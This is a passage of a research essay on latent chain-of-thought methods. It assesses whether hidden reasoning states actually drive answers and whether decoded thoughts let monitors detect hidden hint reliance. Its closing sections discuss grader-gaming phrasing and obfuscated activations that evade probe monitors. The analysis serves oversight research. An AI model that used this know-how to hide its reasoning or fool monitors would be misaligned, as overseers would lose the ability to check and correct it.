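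For the coffee sum, the decoder would have to write "4 × 3 = 12" from the first thought and "20 − 12 = 8" from the second. The decoder is given the correct "4 × 3 =" before it has to produce the 12, and a language model can complete that without help, so the first thought needs to hold only the 4, the 3 and the operation. The decoder isn't given the previous step when it writes the second, so it has to get the 12 from the second thought, but that thought could hold the 4 and the 3 instead and leave the multiplication to the decoder. This is again the problem of an overly powerful probe, because the decoder is an entire language model.

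The step loss raised accuracy on GSM8k in every model they tried.

| Model | Method | Without the step loss | With the step loss | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 36.6% | 44.8% | 42.7% |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 42.0% | 42.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Coconut | 33.2% | 42.2% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | CODI | 52.7% | 56.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | CODI | 60.8% | 62.3% | 71.5% |
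| Llama 3.1 8B | CODI | 61.1% | 64.1% | 71.7% |

Coconut gains far more from the step loss than CODI does, but some of that gain may have little to do with labelling the thoughts. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) raised Coconut's accuracy on GPT-2 from 34.1% to 41.1% without any step loss, by continuing to mix in examples from earlier training stages, where the model still writes out some of its steps. CODI trains on written steps throughout because its teacher produces them, which may be why the step loss adds so little to it on GPT-2.

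Larger decoders lowered the 1-billion-parameter Llama's score from 52.7% with no decoder to 50.4% with a 3-billion-parameter decoder and 50.0% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Wei and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the two models' internal representations. A strong decoder may also work with less information from the thought, though that would explain a lack of improvement better than a drop.

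Later methods change the decoder's target or the decoder itself. In *CoLT*, each thought has to decode to the next reasoning step instead of its own. The paper also describes a backward loss that anchors the thoughts to the text, but its formula stops the gradient from reaching the thoughts, so the loss directly trains only the decoder. The standard version of the looped model in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* uses the model's own output head for supervision, so the readout has less capacity to do the computation itself. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) requires the model to write the entire reasoning from the thoughts alone, without the image or the question. This should make the thoughts a complete record of the solution, but it doesn't make the answer depend on that record.

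### What the decoded steps are evidence of

Wei and colleagues present the decoder as a way to interpret the model, because anyone who keeps it can translate thoughts into text at test time. For a problem about a harvest of 120 watermelons, the thoughts decode to the correct solution: 0.3 × 120 = 36, 120 − 36 = 84, ¾ × 84 = 63 and 84 − 63 = 21. Wei and colleagues give several similar examples and show that the thoughts are further apart than Coconut's. They take this as confirmation that the thoughts encode the reasoning in a meaningful order.

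None of this tests causation, which would require changing a thought to see whether the answer changes with it. Network B would produce equally convincing examples, since its readout also returns the right value every time. The examples also end in correct answers, so they don't show what the decoder would write if the model went wrong.

In *SCIT*, Ding, Huang and Yang (2026) ran a test close to the missing one, but on their own SIM-CoT-style version of GPT-2 instead of the released model. In one of their problems, Alice has 7 red balls and 8 blue ones and gives away 2 red, which leaves 13 balls in total. In the source problem, 11 red balls are left. If the latent positions carry the number of red balls left, copying what the network stored at those positions in the source problem into Alice's problem should change the answer to 11 + 8 = 19.

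A transformer stores keys and values at each position. The keys determine how much later positions attend to that position, and the values are what those later positions receive. Copying only the values from the latent positions made the predicted answer the most likely of a small fixed set in at least 99.6% of cases, both in this model and in one trained with CODI. Copying only the keys had much less effect, as did copying from a problem that had only the final answer in common. This last result is good evidence that the thoughts carry an intermediate quantity and not just a finished answer.

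Ding and colleagues also replaced the stored values with those from a random problem of the same type. In the CODI model, the original answer ranked first only 21% of the time. In the SIM-CoT-style model, the drop was smaller than their 50-point criterion. Its thoughts can determine the answer, but the model may have another way to reach it.

Copying only the current thought vector, which SIM-CoT's decoder reads, also had little effect. That vector could still affect the answer, because the network computes the stored keys and values from the thoughts, and replacing one thought leaves the keys and values from earlier thoughts in place. But the experiment can't show whether the answer depends on the particular information the decoder uses. The result may not extend to larger models. In several tasks with 8-billion-parameter models, copying the latent positions never produced the predicted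 answer, while copying the prompt positions did so at least 97% of the time.

### Thoughts that imitate compressed text

CoLaR gives each thought a vector to match instead of a sentence to produce. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think Silently, Think Fast*, take $c$ consecutive tokens of the written solution, look up the embedding of each (the vector that represents the token as input) and combine them:

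$$e_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}} \sum_{i=1}^{c} e_i$$

Other papers often describe this as an average. Tan and colleagues chose to divide by $\sqrt{c}$ because dividing by $c$ would shrink the spread of the numbers, giving the model vectors unlike its usual embeddings. If each number or sign is one token and $c$ is 5, "4 × 3 = 12" becomes one vector. The target doesn't record the order of the tokens in the group, so "20 − 12" and "12 − 20" have the same target.

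An extra output network called the latent head predicts the mean and spread of the next target from the current hidden state. At test time, the model samples a thought from this predicted distribution and feeds it back in. Another loss trains the ordinary output head to predict a randomly chosen token from each group.

CoLaR also differs from SIM-CoT in its supervised stage, where the model learns to answer from the true compressed embeddings of the reference solution. A SIM-CoT model learns to answer from its own latent thoughts, which may contain little of use early in training. Because the last step of the reference solution normally ends with the answer, a CoLaR model can read the answer from the thoughts much more easily than it can work it out from the question. CoLaR's training therefore strongly encourages the model to use its thoughts, independently of the loss that shapes them.

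### Removing the thoughts and drowning them in noise

Cui and colleagues compared four methods on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. They call Coconut and CODI weakly supervised, because these methods set no targets for individual thoughts, and they call SIM-CoT and CoLaR strongly supervised. They used the version of SIM-CoT built on CODI.

The first experiment varied the number of latent thoughts at test time. With no thoughts, CoLaR solved almost none of the GSM8k problems and fell to about 50% on ProsQA's graph problems, which is chance because each question offers two categories. The other methods, including SIM-CoT, were almost unaffected on ProsQA. On GSM8k, all four methods generally did better with more thoughts, but the Llama model trained with CODI still solved about 30% of the problems with none.

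Then they let the model finish its latent reasoning and, before it answered, added random noise more than 100 times the size of a typical thought. For comparison, they added the same noise to the last token of a written chain of thought.

| Training | GSM8k, Llama | GSM8k, GPT-2 | ProsQA, Llama | ProsQA, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0 → 20.6 | 34.1 → 3.8 | 99.4 → 99.4 | 97.8 → 89.0 |
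| CODI | 55.6 → 27.5 | 43.6 → 8.9 | 100 → 99.6 | 80.8 → 80.8 |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0 → 10.1 | 42.2 → 7.1 | 100 → 97.6 | 80.6 → 75.6 |
| CoLaR | 25.2 → 3.3 | 18.4 → 2.8 | 98.2 → 60.9 | 77.5 → 46.8 |
| Written reasoning | 61.7 → 0.0 | 43.6 → 0.1 | 90.6 → 0.4 | 81.0 → 0.0 |

(Accuracy in per cent, before and after noise.)

The ProsQA results are the most informative because a model that still answers correctly despite this much noise is probably not getting its answer from the thoughts. SIM-CoT lost 2 to 5 points, and removing the thoughts also had little effect. The model largely bypassed its thoughts on this task, even though they had a label for every step and a path to the answer.

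Drops in accuracy are harder to interpret. The models with written reasoning fell to almost zero on a task where guessing would score 50%, so the noise must have stopped most of them from giving a sensible answer. CoLaR fell to 61% and 47%, which is closer to what a model would score if it had lost the relevant information and was guessing.

With Llama on GSM8k, the weakly supervised methods kept more of their original accuracy (56% for Coconut and 49% for CODI) than the strongly supervised ones (18% for SIM-CoT and 13% for CoLaR). The GPT-2 results don't follow this pattern. Coconut, which has no targets for its thoughts, kept the least (11%), and the others kept between 15% and 20%.

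Comparing CODI with and without SIM-CoT's decoder is the closest thing here to a matched control. On Llama, the two models have almost the same accuracy before the noise, but after it CODI gets 27.5% and SIM-CoT gets 10.1%. CODI's figure is close to the 28.8% that Wei and colleagues report for the same Llama model trained only on answers. It looks as if CODI can fall back on answering directly and that the step loss weakens that fallback. On GPT-2, the difference between the two models is less than two points.

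### Strength of supervision or kind

Cui and colleagues conclude that stronger supervision reduces shortcuts, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of supervision strength because the methods differ in too many other ways. SIM-CoT and CoLaR both count as strongly supervised, but only CoLaR depends on its thoughts for ProsQA, and only CoLaR's supervised training shows the model the reference solution while it learns to answer. CoLaR is also much less accurate than the others on GSM8k.

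An experiment in their appendix is better evidence, and it suggests that strength is not the explanation. They made two changes to Coconut's training on GPT-2. The first kept mixing in examples from earlier stages. The second trained each early stage only on the next written step, without the remaining steps or the answer, so that the model would not see the answer at every stage and learn to jump to it from the question. Accuracy on ProsQA after noise stayed above 93% with only one of the changes, but fell from 93.6% to 4.4% with both.

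No thought in that model had its own target, so per-thought labels aren't necessary to make a model depend on its thoughts. SIM-CoT on the same task shows that they aren't sufficient either. Whether the training rewards a direct route from the question to the answer seems to matter more. The exact size of the drop deserves some caution. A score of 4.4% is far below chance, so the noise must have done more than erase information, and unmodified Coconut scores 97.8% under noise in the same table but 89.0% in the main results.

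The claimed drawback of strong supervision is a loss of diversity. Cui and colleagues had each model answer every GSM8k problem 100 times with random sampling and counted the different answers.

| Model | Modified Coconut | CODI | SIM-CoT | CoLaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15.8 | 13.0 | 13.6 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.0 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 7.6 |

Cui and colleagues see a trade-off in which tighter targets make a latent thought less able to represent several possibilities at once. The evidence is weak. SIM-CoT gives slightly more varied answers than CODI on both models, and CoLaR's answers are unusually uniform only on GPT-2. Cui and colleagues suggest that CODI's shortcuts may reduce the variety of its answers, which is possible but makes the trade-off hard to test with these methods.

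The variety may not be very useful, either. With 100 attempts per problem, the modified Coconut on GPT-2 produced the right answer at least once on 69% of the problems, but its most common answer was right on only 39%. Many different answers may just reflect the model's uncertainty.

### Can the decoder reveal reliance on a hint?

A monitor would want the decoded text to show when a model's answer didn't come from the reasoning it was supposed to do. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested this by adding a correct hint to each question, such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". They counted a model as relying on the hint if it answered correctly with the hint but not without it.

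The released CODI and SIM-CoT models didn't follow hints in maths, so Ferreira and colleagues fine-tuned all their models until they did. They then trained several monitors to detect reliance on a hint from the hinted run alone. Some monitors were language models that read either the answer alone or the answer with a translation of the thoughts. Another was a probe on the hidden states at the answer tokens. The table gives each monitor's AUROC for SIM-CoT. Maths covers GSM8k and a new set of word problems, and question answering covers two sets of commonsense questions.

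| What the monitor reads | Maths, familiar data | Maths, new data | Questions, familiar data | Questions, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer text only | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Answer and decoder text | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Answer and logit-lens tokens | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Hidden states at the answer | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

(The paper gives the scores on new data and the change from familiar data, from which the familiar scores follow to within about 0.01.)

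The decoder's text adds almost nothing to the answer on familiar data, and in maths it makes the monitor worse on new data. The logit lens does considerably better on the same thoughts in familiar maths, so those thoughts contain information about the hint that the decoder's text leaves out. This is a poor result for a readout the model was trained to satisfy. One likely reason is that the decoder was trained to write reference steps rather than to report what the model did.

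In a newspaper-delivery problem, for example, the model gives the hinted answer, 193, while the decoder writes steps that include the incorrect "1980−198=1710" and never reach 193. In principle, a contradiction like that could expose the hint, as it does in models with written reasoning. When those models relied on a hint in maths, the answer contradicted the last written step 79% of the time, compared with 4% when they didn't. But SIM-CoT's decoder is noisy and repetitive in maths generally, so a bad step in its output is a much weaker sign that the model used a hint.

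In question answering, the decoder had collapsed and produced text beginning "People" for every thought. Written reasoning did not help much there either, because a model can easily argue plausibly for whatever answer the hint suggests. The probe on the answer state was the best monitor for most of the models, but for SIM-CoT in question answering it did no better than reading the answer, and it was close to chance on new questions.

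Ferreira and colleagues conclude that detecting hints depends more on the task and on access to hidden states than on whether the reasoning is written or latent. They tested only one model, with 1 billion parameters, which they had trained to rely on hints. The probe also shows only that this reliance can be decoded when the model answers, which is weak evidence about whether the thoughts played a part in it.

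### Visual latents that match their targets and go unused

Latent visual reasoning trains states to match a target more literally. A model that handles images and text produces several latent vectors before it answers, and each is trained to resemble the embedding of a relevant part of the image. Researchers often measure the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

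*Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026) trained five variants of one such method on the same 3-billion-parameter model and the same data, and tested them on 191 visual-search questions. One variant added noise to the image embeddings during training, and another dropped the matching loss after 1,500 of its 2,500 steps. Two more split the latents into stages that moved from a wider region of the image to the target.

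| Variant | Cosine similarity to target | Accuracy | Change with latents set to zero | Change with latents from another question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.555 | 70.2% | −2.6 | +1.6 |
| Added noise | 0.556 | 71.7% | −2.6 | −0.5 |
| Matching loss dropped | 0.464 | 69.6% | −1.1 | +2.1 |
| Two stages | 0.777 | 57.1% | 0.0 | +2.1 |
| Three stages | 0.769 | 57.1% | +2.1 | +2.6 |

The correlation between similarity and accuracy across the five variants is −0.94, but it depends entirely on the two staged variants, which match their targets best and answer worst. Among the other three, the correlation is about +0.7, though three points are too few to establish a trend. A closer match to the target can therefore go with much worse answers, but the match may not be the cause, since the staged variants also arrange their latents differently.

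The interventions are stronger evidence. Zeroing the latents, adding noise to them or swapping in latents from another question never changed accuracy by more than 4.2 points, or about eight questions, and sometimes improved it. Zhang and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the letter of the correct answer. Probes on the last latent were right 33% to 42% of the time, compared with 37% for always guessing the most common letter. Probes on the state that produces the answer were right 49% to 69% of the time.

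Zhang and colleagues argue that the matching loss works by changing the weights that the latents share with the rest of the model. The same thing probably happened in the code model of Ashuach and colleagues, where training with labels on idle states led the lower layers to trace the calls. But all five variants in Zhang and colleagues' study began training with the matching loss, so there is no control to show that it helped.

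Other visual models bypass their latents too. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, tested four published models on two benchmarks. For every model and benchmark, at least one uninformative replacement, such as zeros or latents made from an unrelated image, kept accuracy within 2 points of the original. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) changed the image and question instead. The latents of three models hardly changed, so they can't have carried much information about the particular problem. *UniVLR* (2026) is a partial exception. Setting its latents to zero lowered accuracy on one test from 58.8% to 53.2%, and replacing them all with copies of the first lowered it on another from 78.8% to 73.0%. Copying is the better test because a real latent is closer to the model's usual input than zeros are,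 but most of the accuracy remained in both cases.

Viveiros and colleagues have a convincing explanation for the bypass. The usual target is a crop of the image, which the model already receives as input. When they gave one of the models the true target latents at test time, it scored 79%, the same as a model trained with meaningless placeholders. They then retrained it with the relevant part of the image masked out, so that only the latents contained it. It scored 75% with the true latents and 59% to 61% with uninformative ones. The architecture and the type of target were unchanged, and the model used its latents because they provided information missing from the masked image.

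They also built a task in which the model has to work out how a Tetris-like shape rotates, with a picture of the rotation as the target. The model got 86% right with the true latents but 33% with latents it generated itself, about the same as a model trained on placeholders. Guessing would get 25%. The model had learned to depend on its latents but not to produce good ones, and those it produced tended to be nearly the same for every problem.

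CoLaR may have a milder form of the same problem. Its training also gives the model the true targets, which contain the worked solution, so training encourages the model to rely on them. At test time it has to use its own predictions instead. That would explain why it fails without its thoughts and why it solves only 25% of GSM8k problems on a Llama model that reaches 56% with CODI.

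## Rewarding hidden steps, and how faithfulness changes during training

SIM-CoT and CoLaR took a target for each thought from a written solution. A looped model has no obvious target for its state after, say, the third of eight passes, because a written solution doesn't show how far the model should have got by then. *LSRL* (Ren, 2025) therefore had another language model grade what each pass decodes to, and used the grades as rewards.

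### Grades for unfinished drafts

Ren worked with Huginn, a looped transformer with 3.5 billion parameters. Each pass through the loop computes

$$s_{k+1} = R_\theta([e; s_k])$$

Here $s_k$ is the hidden state after $k$ passes, $e$ is the embedded input and $R_\theta$ is the repeated block. Normally the output layers decode only the final state. Ren also had them decode every earlier one, which gave eight drafts of a solution from eight passes. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored each draft for the quality of its reasoning and its progress towards the answer. With $R_k$ as the average of the two scores for draft $k$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the reward is

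$$R = 0.7 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{answer right}] + 0.3 \sum_{k=1}^{8} 0.99^{\,k-1} R_k$$

Huginn attempts each problem eight times, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. Ren says the reward weights favour the outcome, but the formula as written sums eight terms, so perfect drafts earn about 2.3 and a right answer earns 0.7. A wrong answer with convincing drafts can therefore earn more than a right answer with unconvincing ones.

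| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, 8 passes | 13.5% | 5.6% | 24.1% |
| Rewarded for the answer | 14.5% | 6.3% | 24.6% |
| Rewarded for the answer and the drafts | 17.8% | 6.9% | 26.1% |
| Huginn, 32 passes, no rewards | 24.9% | 11.2% | 28.0% |

Training used only 500 GSM8K problems. Grading the drafts raised GSM8K accuracy 3.2 points above what the answer reward alone achieved, or about 42 more right answers out of 1,319. With four passes instead of eight, the grades made almost no difference. Ren suspects that the states then contain too little reasoning to grade.

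Ren did not swap, remove or edit any of the states, so these results don't show whether the answer depends on the drafts' content. In one example, John makes planks from trees and sells tables made from the planks. In the trained model's third draft, John sells the planks themselves and makes a profit of $222,000, but the final draft gives the correct $12,000. The loop computes each state from the previous one, so the third state is on the path to the answer. But the loop also receives the question again at every pass, so it can discard an earlier result. The final draft also includes four steps of working, so some of the arithmetic may happen in the text.

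The grades affect the hidden states less directly than a readout loss does. Ren's method combines all the grades for an attempt into one number, which raises or lowers the probability of the final written solution. No gradient passes through the earlier drafts, and the training signal doesn't identify which pass earned the reward. The gain might therefore come from having a grader that gives partial credit, whether or not it has access to the hidden states. Grading only the final draft would have tested this. Ren also acknowledges that the model could learn to use phrasing that scores well without reasoning any better.

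*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (Williams and Tureci, 2026) spreads the answer reward over all the passes, without using an external grader. It rewards every pass for the probability it gives to each token of a successful solution. In a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on four maths benchmarks by 10.9 points compared with rewarding only the last pass. Each pass gets its own gradient, but all passes have the same target. When the model is about to write the 8 in the coffee sum, the method rewards every pass for predicting 8 but doesn't reward any pass for holding the 12.

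### Labelled states that also supply the answer

LOTUS, the looped model in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, places six blocks of 25 latent positions between the question and the answer, and runs the whole model over them six times. After the last pass, the model's own output head is trained to predict the first written step from the first block, the second step from the second block, and so on. A final run then produces the answer using these same states, and it can also attend to the question.

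A 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 70.0% on GSM8K with LOTUS, 71.5% with written reasoning and 38.3% with no reasoning. The researchers then changed one part of LOTUS at a time.

| Version | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Full method | 70.0% |
| No step loss | 63.3% |
| Step loss applied during the loop instead of after it | 68.2% |
| Step loss through a separate decoder | 69.9% |
| One latent position per block | 49.7% |
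| Four passes | 52.6% |
| Two passes | 14.6% |

The step loss accounts for less than 7 points of the gain over answering directly. Even the version trained without this loss probably learned from written steps, because LOTUS starts from a model trained on written reasoning and uses Coconut's training stages.

The two-pass result is indirect evidence that the answer depends on the latent blocks. If the two-pass model could ignore its blocks and work from the question, it should have scored about 38%. It scored 14.6%, which suggests that it relied on blocks that were still too undeveloped after two passes to be useful. But poorly tuned training could produce the same result, and nobody has tested the dependence directly by swapping the blocks between problems.

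The readout is fairly accurate, with the output head ranking the correct token of the written solution first at 70.9% of positions. This falls to 9.4% without the step loss, as expected. It also falls to 9.1% without the answer loss, which is surprising because the step loss trains exactly this readout. The researchers' explanation is that the answer loss makes the blocks work together. Checkpoint selection may also have hurt the step-only run, because the researchers normally keep the checkpoint with the best answer accuracy, and that measure means little for a model that never learned to answer.

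Wrong answers show the limits of this readout. In a problem about vacuum cleaners, the correct answer is 18, but the model outputs 30. The last block decodes to a valid chain of results ending in 18, while other numbers, including 30, appear elsewhere in the blocks, so a reader could not tell from them which number the model would use. The paper presents these decoded steps only as a diagnostic.

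An interchange intervention could test the blocks directly, for example by replacing the coffee sum's 12 with 15 in the first block and checking whether the answer becomes 5. The swap would have to come before the last pass, because after that pass the second block already holds the 8 and the model could copy the answer from there.

### Supervising the steps or the space

LOTUS mixes two training signals that Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, separate. *Trajectory supervision* trains the thoughts so far to help the model write the steps that come next, as Coconut's stages do. *Space supervision* trains each thought to represent its own step. If $L_t$ is the thought for written step $S_t$, the two losses are roughly

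$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trajectory}} = -\log p(S_{t+1} \mid L_1, \dots, L_t), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{space}} = -\log q(S_t \mid L_t)$$

Space supervision is a readout loss. In the coffee sum, it trains the first thought so that a decoder $q$ can recover "4 × 3 = 12" from it. Trajectory supervision trains the same thought to help the model write the next step, "20 − 12 = 8". This rewards the rest of the network for using the thought, though the network can also use the question directly.

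Chen and colleagues tried the signals separately and together on GPT-2. They used two forms of space supervision: a decoder like SIM-CoT's and a penalty on the distance between the thought and the average embedding of the step's tokens. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

| | No space supervision | Distance penalty | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer loss only | 18.3% | 13.1% | 18.2% |
| With trajectory supervision | 31.2% | 23.2% | 34.9% |

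A model with no thoughts scored 18.7%, and one with written reasoning scored 43.1%. The decoder did not help by itself, but it added almost 4 points to trajectory supervision, or 8 points with two thoughts per step. Accuracy with trajectory supervision fell to 24.7% without restarting the optimiser at each stage.

Chen and colleagues conclude that space supervision makes a step recoverable without guaranteeing that the model uses it. The principle is right, but their experiment may not demonstrate it. When they fitted new probes to the finished models, they found that adding the decoder to the answer-only model had made its thoughts barely more readable. One probe's loss was 0.82 without the decoder, 0.78 with it, and 0.38 with both the decoder and trajectory supervision. The model may therefore have failed to encode the steps, rather than encoding them and not using them.

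They also argue that the information a probe can recover limits how accurate a model can be. One of their own models is an exception. The model trained with both trajectory supervision and the distance penalty had the least readable thoughts of all, yet it was more accurate than every answer-only model.

Chen and colleagues attribute the harm from the distance penalty to its target, because an average embedding loses the order of the tokens. But a model given the true averages as input reached 41.2%, close to the score with written reasoning. The greater difficulty seems to be getting the model to produce the right vectors itself, which was also the problem in the shape-rotation task.

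Trajectory supervision has a weakness that these accuracy figures don't show. By Coconut's final stage, no written steps are left to predict, so only the answer loss remains.

### More accurate and less responsive

Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, followed models through training to see what happens as the written steps disappear. They used ProsQA's graph problems, which each offer two answers. For each problem, an algorithm searched for a single link whose replacement would make the other answer correct. For example, changing "every grimpus is a rorpus" to "every grimpus is a bompus" can move the end of the path from "rorpus" to "bompus". The algorithm found and verified such an edit for 405 of the 500 test problems.

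Their measure, *counterfactual responsiveness*, is the share of originally correct answers that change as they should:

$$\mathrm{CFR} = \Pr\big(\hat y(x') = B \mid \hat y(x) = A\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original problem with correct answer $A$, $x'$ is the edited problem with correct answer $B$, and $\hat y$ is the model's answer. The table follows GPT-2 trained with Coconut.

| Epoch | Written steps replaced, at most | Accuracy | Counterfactual responsiveness |
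|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 67.9% | 72% |
| 15 | 2 | 79.5% | 68% |
| 16 | 3 | 83.7% | 38% |
| 20 | 3 | 90.6% | 28% |
| 30 | 5 | 96.8% | 20% |
| 48 | 6 | 96.5% | 17% |

By the end, the model was right on nearly every original problem but usually kept its old answer after the edit. With written reasoning, accuracy was lower, at about 76%, but responsiveness was 73%. A model trained only on answers got 80% right with a responsiveness of 0.3%. ProsQA must therefore contain some regularity that lets a model predict the answer without following the path, and the edits evidently leave it in place.

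CODI's responsiveness was never high. It stayed below 1% for the first 18 epochs and was only 4% at the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, although Jin and colleagues had to adapt CODI to this task themselves. The two methods differed in the same way in Llama models with 1 billion parameters.

At epoch 48, Coconut answered 97% of problems correctly after edits that preserved the answer, compared with 21% after edits that changed it. This rules out unfamiliar wording or general confusion as the explanation for the result, but not a more specific difficulty with the altered graphs. A model that ignored every edit would also show this pattern.

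Responsiveness fell most between epochs 15 and 16, when training replaced the third written step. It dropped by 31 points, and by 45 and 39 points in two repeat runs. The drop was largest on three-step problems, because they no longer had any written steps. Between epochs within a stage, responsiveness hardly changed on average. When Jin and colleagues delayed this replacement by six epochs, responsiveness stayed between 64% and 69% until the replacement, then dropped to 44% in one epoch.

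### Did the thoughts ever carry the path?

The interventions suggest that Coconut's answers never depended much on its thoughts, even while the model was following most of the edits. Replacing all the thoughts with noise of the same size changed 14% of ProsQA answers at epoch 6, 6.5% at epoch 15 and none at epoch 48. The model was probably tracing the path in the remaining written steps.

Jin and colleagues also swapped thoughts between the original and edited versions of each problem. Across epochs 15, 16 and 48, swapping all the thoughts changed only 2 of 2,430 answers. This is weak evidence at epoch 15, because 83% of the edits alter only the last link and the model's two thoughts represent the first two links. By epoch 48, the thoughts represent the whole path, and the model still answered both versions correctly for 65 pairs. If those answers came from the thoughts, they should have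 switched, but at most two did. Even the model's remaining responsiveness to the edits therefore seems to come from the question itself.

The GSM8K results were more mixed. Jin and colleagues had no solver to verify edits to word problems, so they measured only how often replacing Coconut's thoughts changed the answer. They trained one model to produce the number and another to choose between the right number and a wrong one. Replacing the thoughts with noise changed 64% of the first model's answers early in training and 87% at the end. For the second model, the share fell from 32% to 10%. Substituting thoughts from other questions had similar effects.

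The models were trained separately on the different formats, so the format may not be the only cause. But a model can often choose the more plausible of two numbers without working out either, while producing the number usually requires the intermediate results. Coconut beat written reasoning on the choices, where it used its thoughts less (86.8% against 82.8%), and lost to it on the open answers (35.6% against 44.6%). This makes it harder to interpret a result from Chen and colleagues, whose trajectory-supervised model scored 97.4% on a logic task where written reasoning scored 80.8%. Without edits or swaps, the higher score could reflect better hidden reasoning or a better shortcut.

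### Putting the step labels back

Jin and colleagues tried two changes to Coconut's training. One was a readout loss, which trained the state that becomes thought $j$ to predict, through the model's output head, the first token of the category reached at step $j$. The other was replay, which 30% of the time trained the model on each example at an earlier stage, with at least one step still written out.

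All the models below started from epoch 5, before any step had become latent. Jin and colleagues tested them with six thoughts and no text, and again with two thoughts followed by written steps.

| Training | Accuracy, thoughts only | CFR, thoughts only | Accuracy, with later steps written | CFR, with later steps written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.6% | 10% | 89.5% | 10% |
| Step labels | 95.6% | 30% | 84.6% | 27% |
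| Replay | 91.7% | 9% | 83.6% | 53% |
| Both | 95.8% | 28% | 88.0% | 56% |

Step labels tripled responsiveness and raised accuracy. A readout loss can therefore make a model follow the required path more often, which is more useful than making its hidden states readable. But about 70% of the originally correct answers still failed to follow the edit, and the measure covers only the answers. The labels could have taught the shared layers to trace links without making the answer depend on the labelled thoughts, as probably happened in the code model of Ashuach and colleagues. Repeating the thought swaps on the model trained with step labels would test this.

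Replay did not help the model when it reasoned only in thoughts. Cui and colleagues likewise found that mixing in earlier training stages was not enough to make Coconut depend on its thoughts. Replay instead preserved the model's ability to trace the path in writing, and the model did so when it was allowed to.

### When to test and what to reward

A test at the end of training can show that a model ignores its hidden steps, but by then the cause may be hard to find. Coconut's largest loss of responsiveness happened in a single epoch, so the most useful checkpoints are those just before and after the training objective changes. Results should also be separated by number of reasoning steps, since short problems lose their written steps first. Any later training that rewards only answers is a reason to test again, because it applies the same pressure as Coconut's final stage.

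Choosing a checkpoint by accuracy can favour a less responsive one. For Coconut on ProsQA, choosing by validation accuracy gave epoch 48, by which point responsiveness had fallen to 17%. Adding edited problems to the validation set would penalise checkpoints that keep their old answers, at least on tasks where a solver can compute the new ones.

The same edits could improve the reward. Ren's reward depends on right answers and plausible drafts, so a model like network B could get the full reward by producing the two separately. Rewarding the model only when it solves both versions of an edited problem would remove the benefit of a shortcut that ignores the edit, but the model could still solve both from the question without using its hidden steps. To reward their use, training would have to copy the thoughts from one version into the other and reward the answer those thoughts imply, which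 is a form of interchange intervention training. Where no causal model can supply that answer, a grader like Ren's or a probe has to judge the states or the text decoded from them.

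## Probe scores used as rewards and penalties

A probe is an attractive source of rewards because it can score hidden states without needing a worked solution. The readout losses in earlier sections trained a network to encode known values, such as the 12 in the coffee sum. When a probe's score is the reward, the probe determines what counts as good, as Ren's grader did for decoded drafts of a solution. A probe takes much less compute to run than that grader, and it can be fitted to properties that are hard to judge from text, such as whether a claim is true. But training can raise the probe's score without changing the property it is meant to measure.

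### Three ways to raise the score

Suppose a model writes that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1931 (it opened in 1937), and a probe on the model's hidden states estimates the chance that the claim is true. Rewarding a high score could train the model to give the right year or express uncertainty. It could also change the hidden states so that the model still writes 1931 but the probe misses the error. Or it could train the model to add a phrase like "according to official records" to the wrong year, which might raise the score if such phrases often accompanied true claims in the probe's training data.

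*Obfuscated activations* are hidden states that a readout scores as free of some property although the model's behaviour shows it. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found that many patterns of activation can produce similar behaviour, including patterns that probes miss. This is unsurprising, because a probe constrains only the part of the state that it reads, so a readout loss leaves the other directions free. On a hard task, writing SQL database queries, obfuscation did make the model less accurate.

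Misleading wording at least leaves something in the text for a person to notice. Obfuscated activations may leave nothing.

### Which model the probe reads

Which of these changes training can produce depends on how the score reaches the weights. Let $\pi_\theta$ be a model with weights $\theta$, $y$ the text it writes in response to a prompt $x$, $h_\theta(x,y)$ its hidden states, and $p$ the probe's score. The gradient of the average score has two terms:

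$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[p(h_\theta(x,y))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[p(h_\theta(x,y))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\,p(h_\theta(x,y))\big]$$

The first term makes high-scoring texts more likely. The second raises the score by changing the hidden states behind a text without changing the text itself. If a developer lets the gradient pass through the probe, as a readout loss does, training includes the second term and so directly rewards obfuscation. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term because it treats the score as a fixed number attached to each text.

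Even without the second term, the hidden states shift as the weights change, so a probe fitted at the start of training may gradually become less accurate. Developers can avoid this by having a frozen copy of the original model process the trained model's text and applying the probe to the copy's hidden states. The score then depends only on the text.

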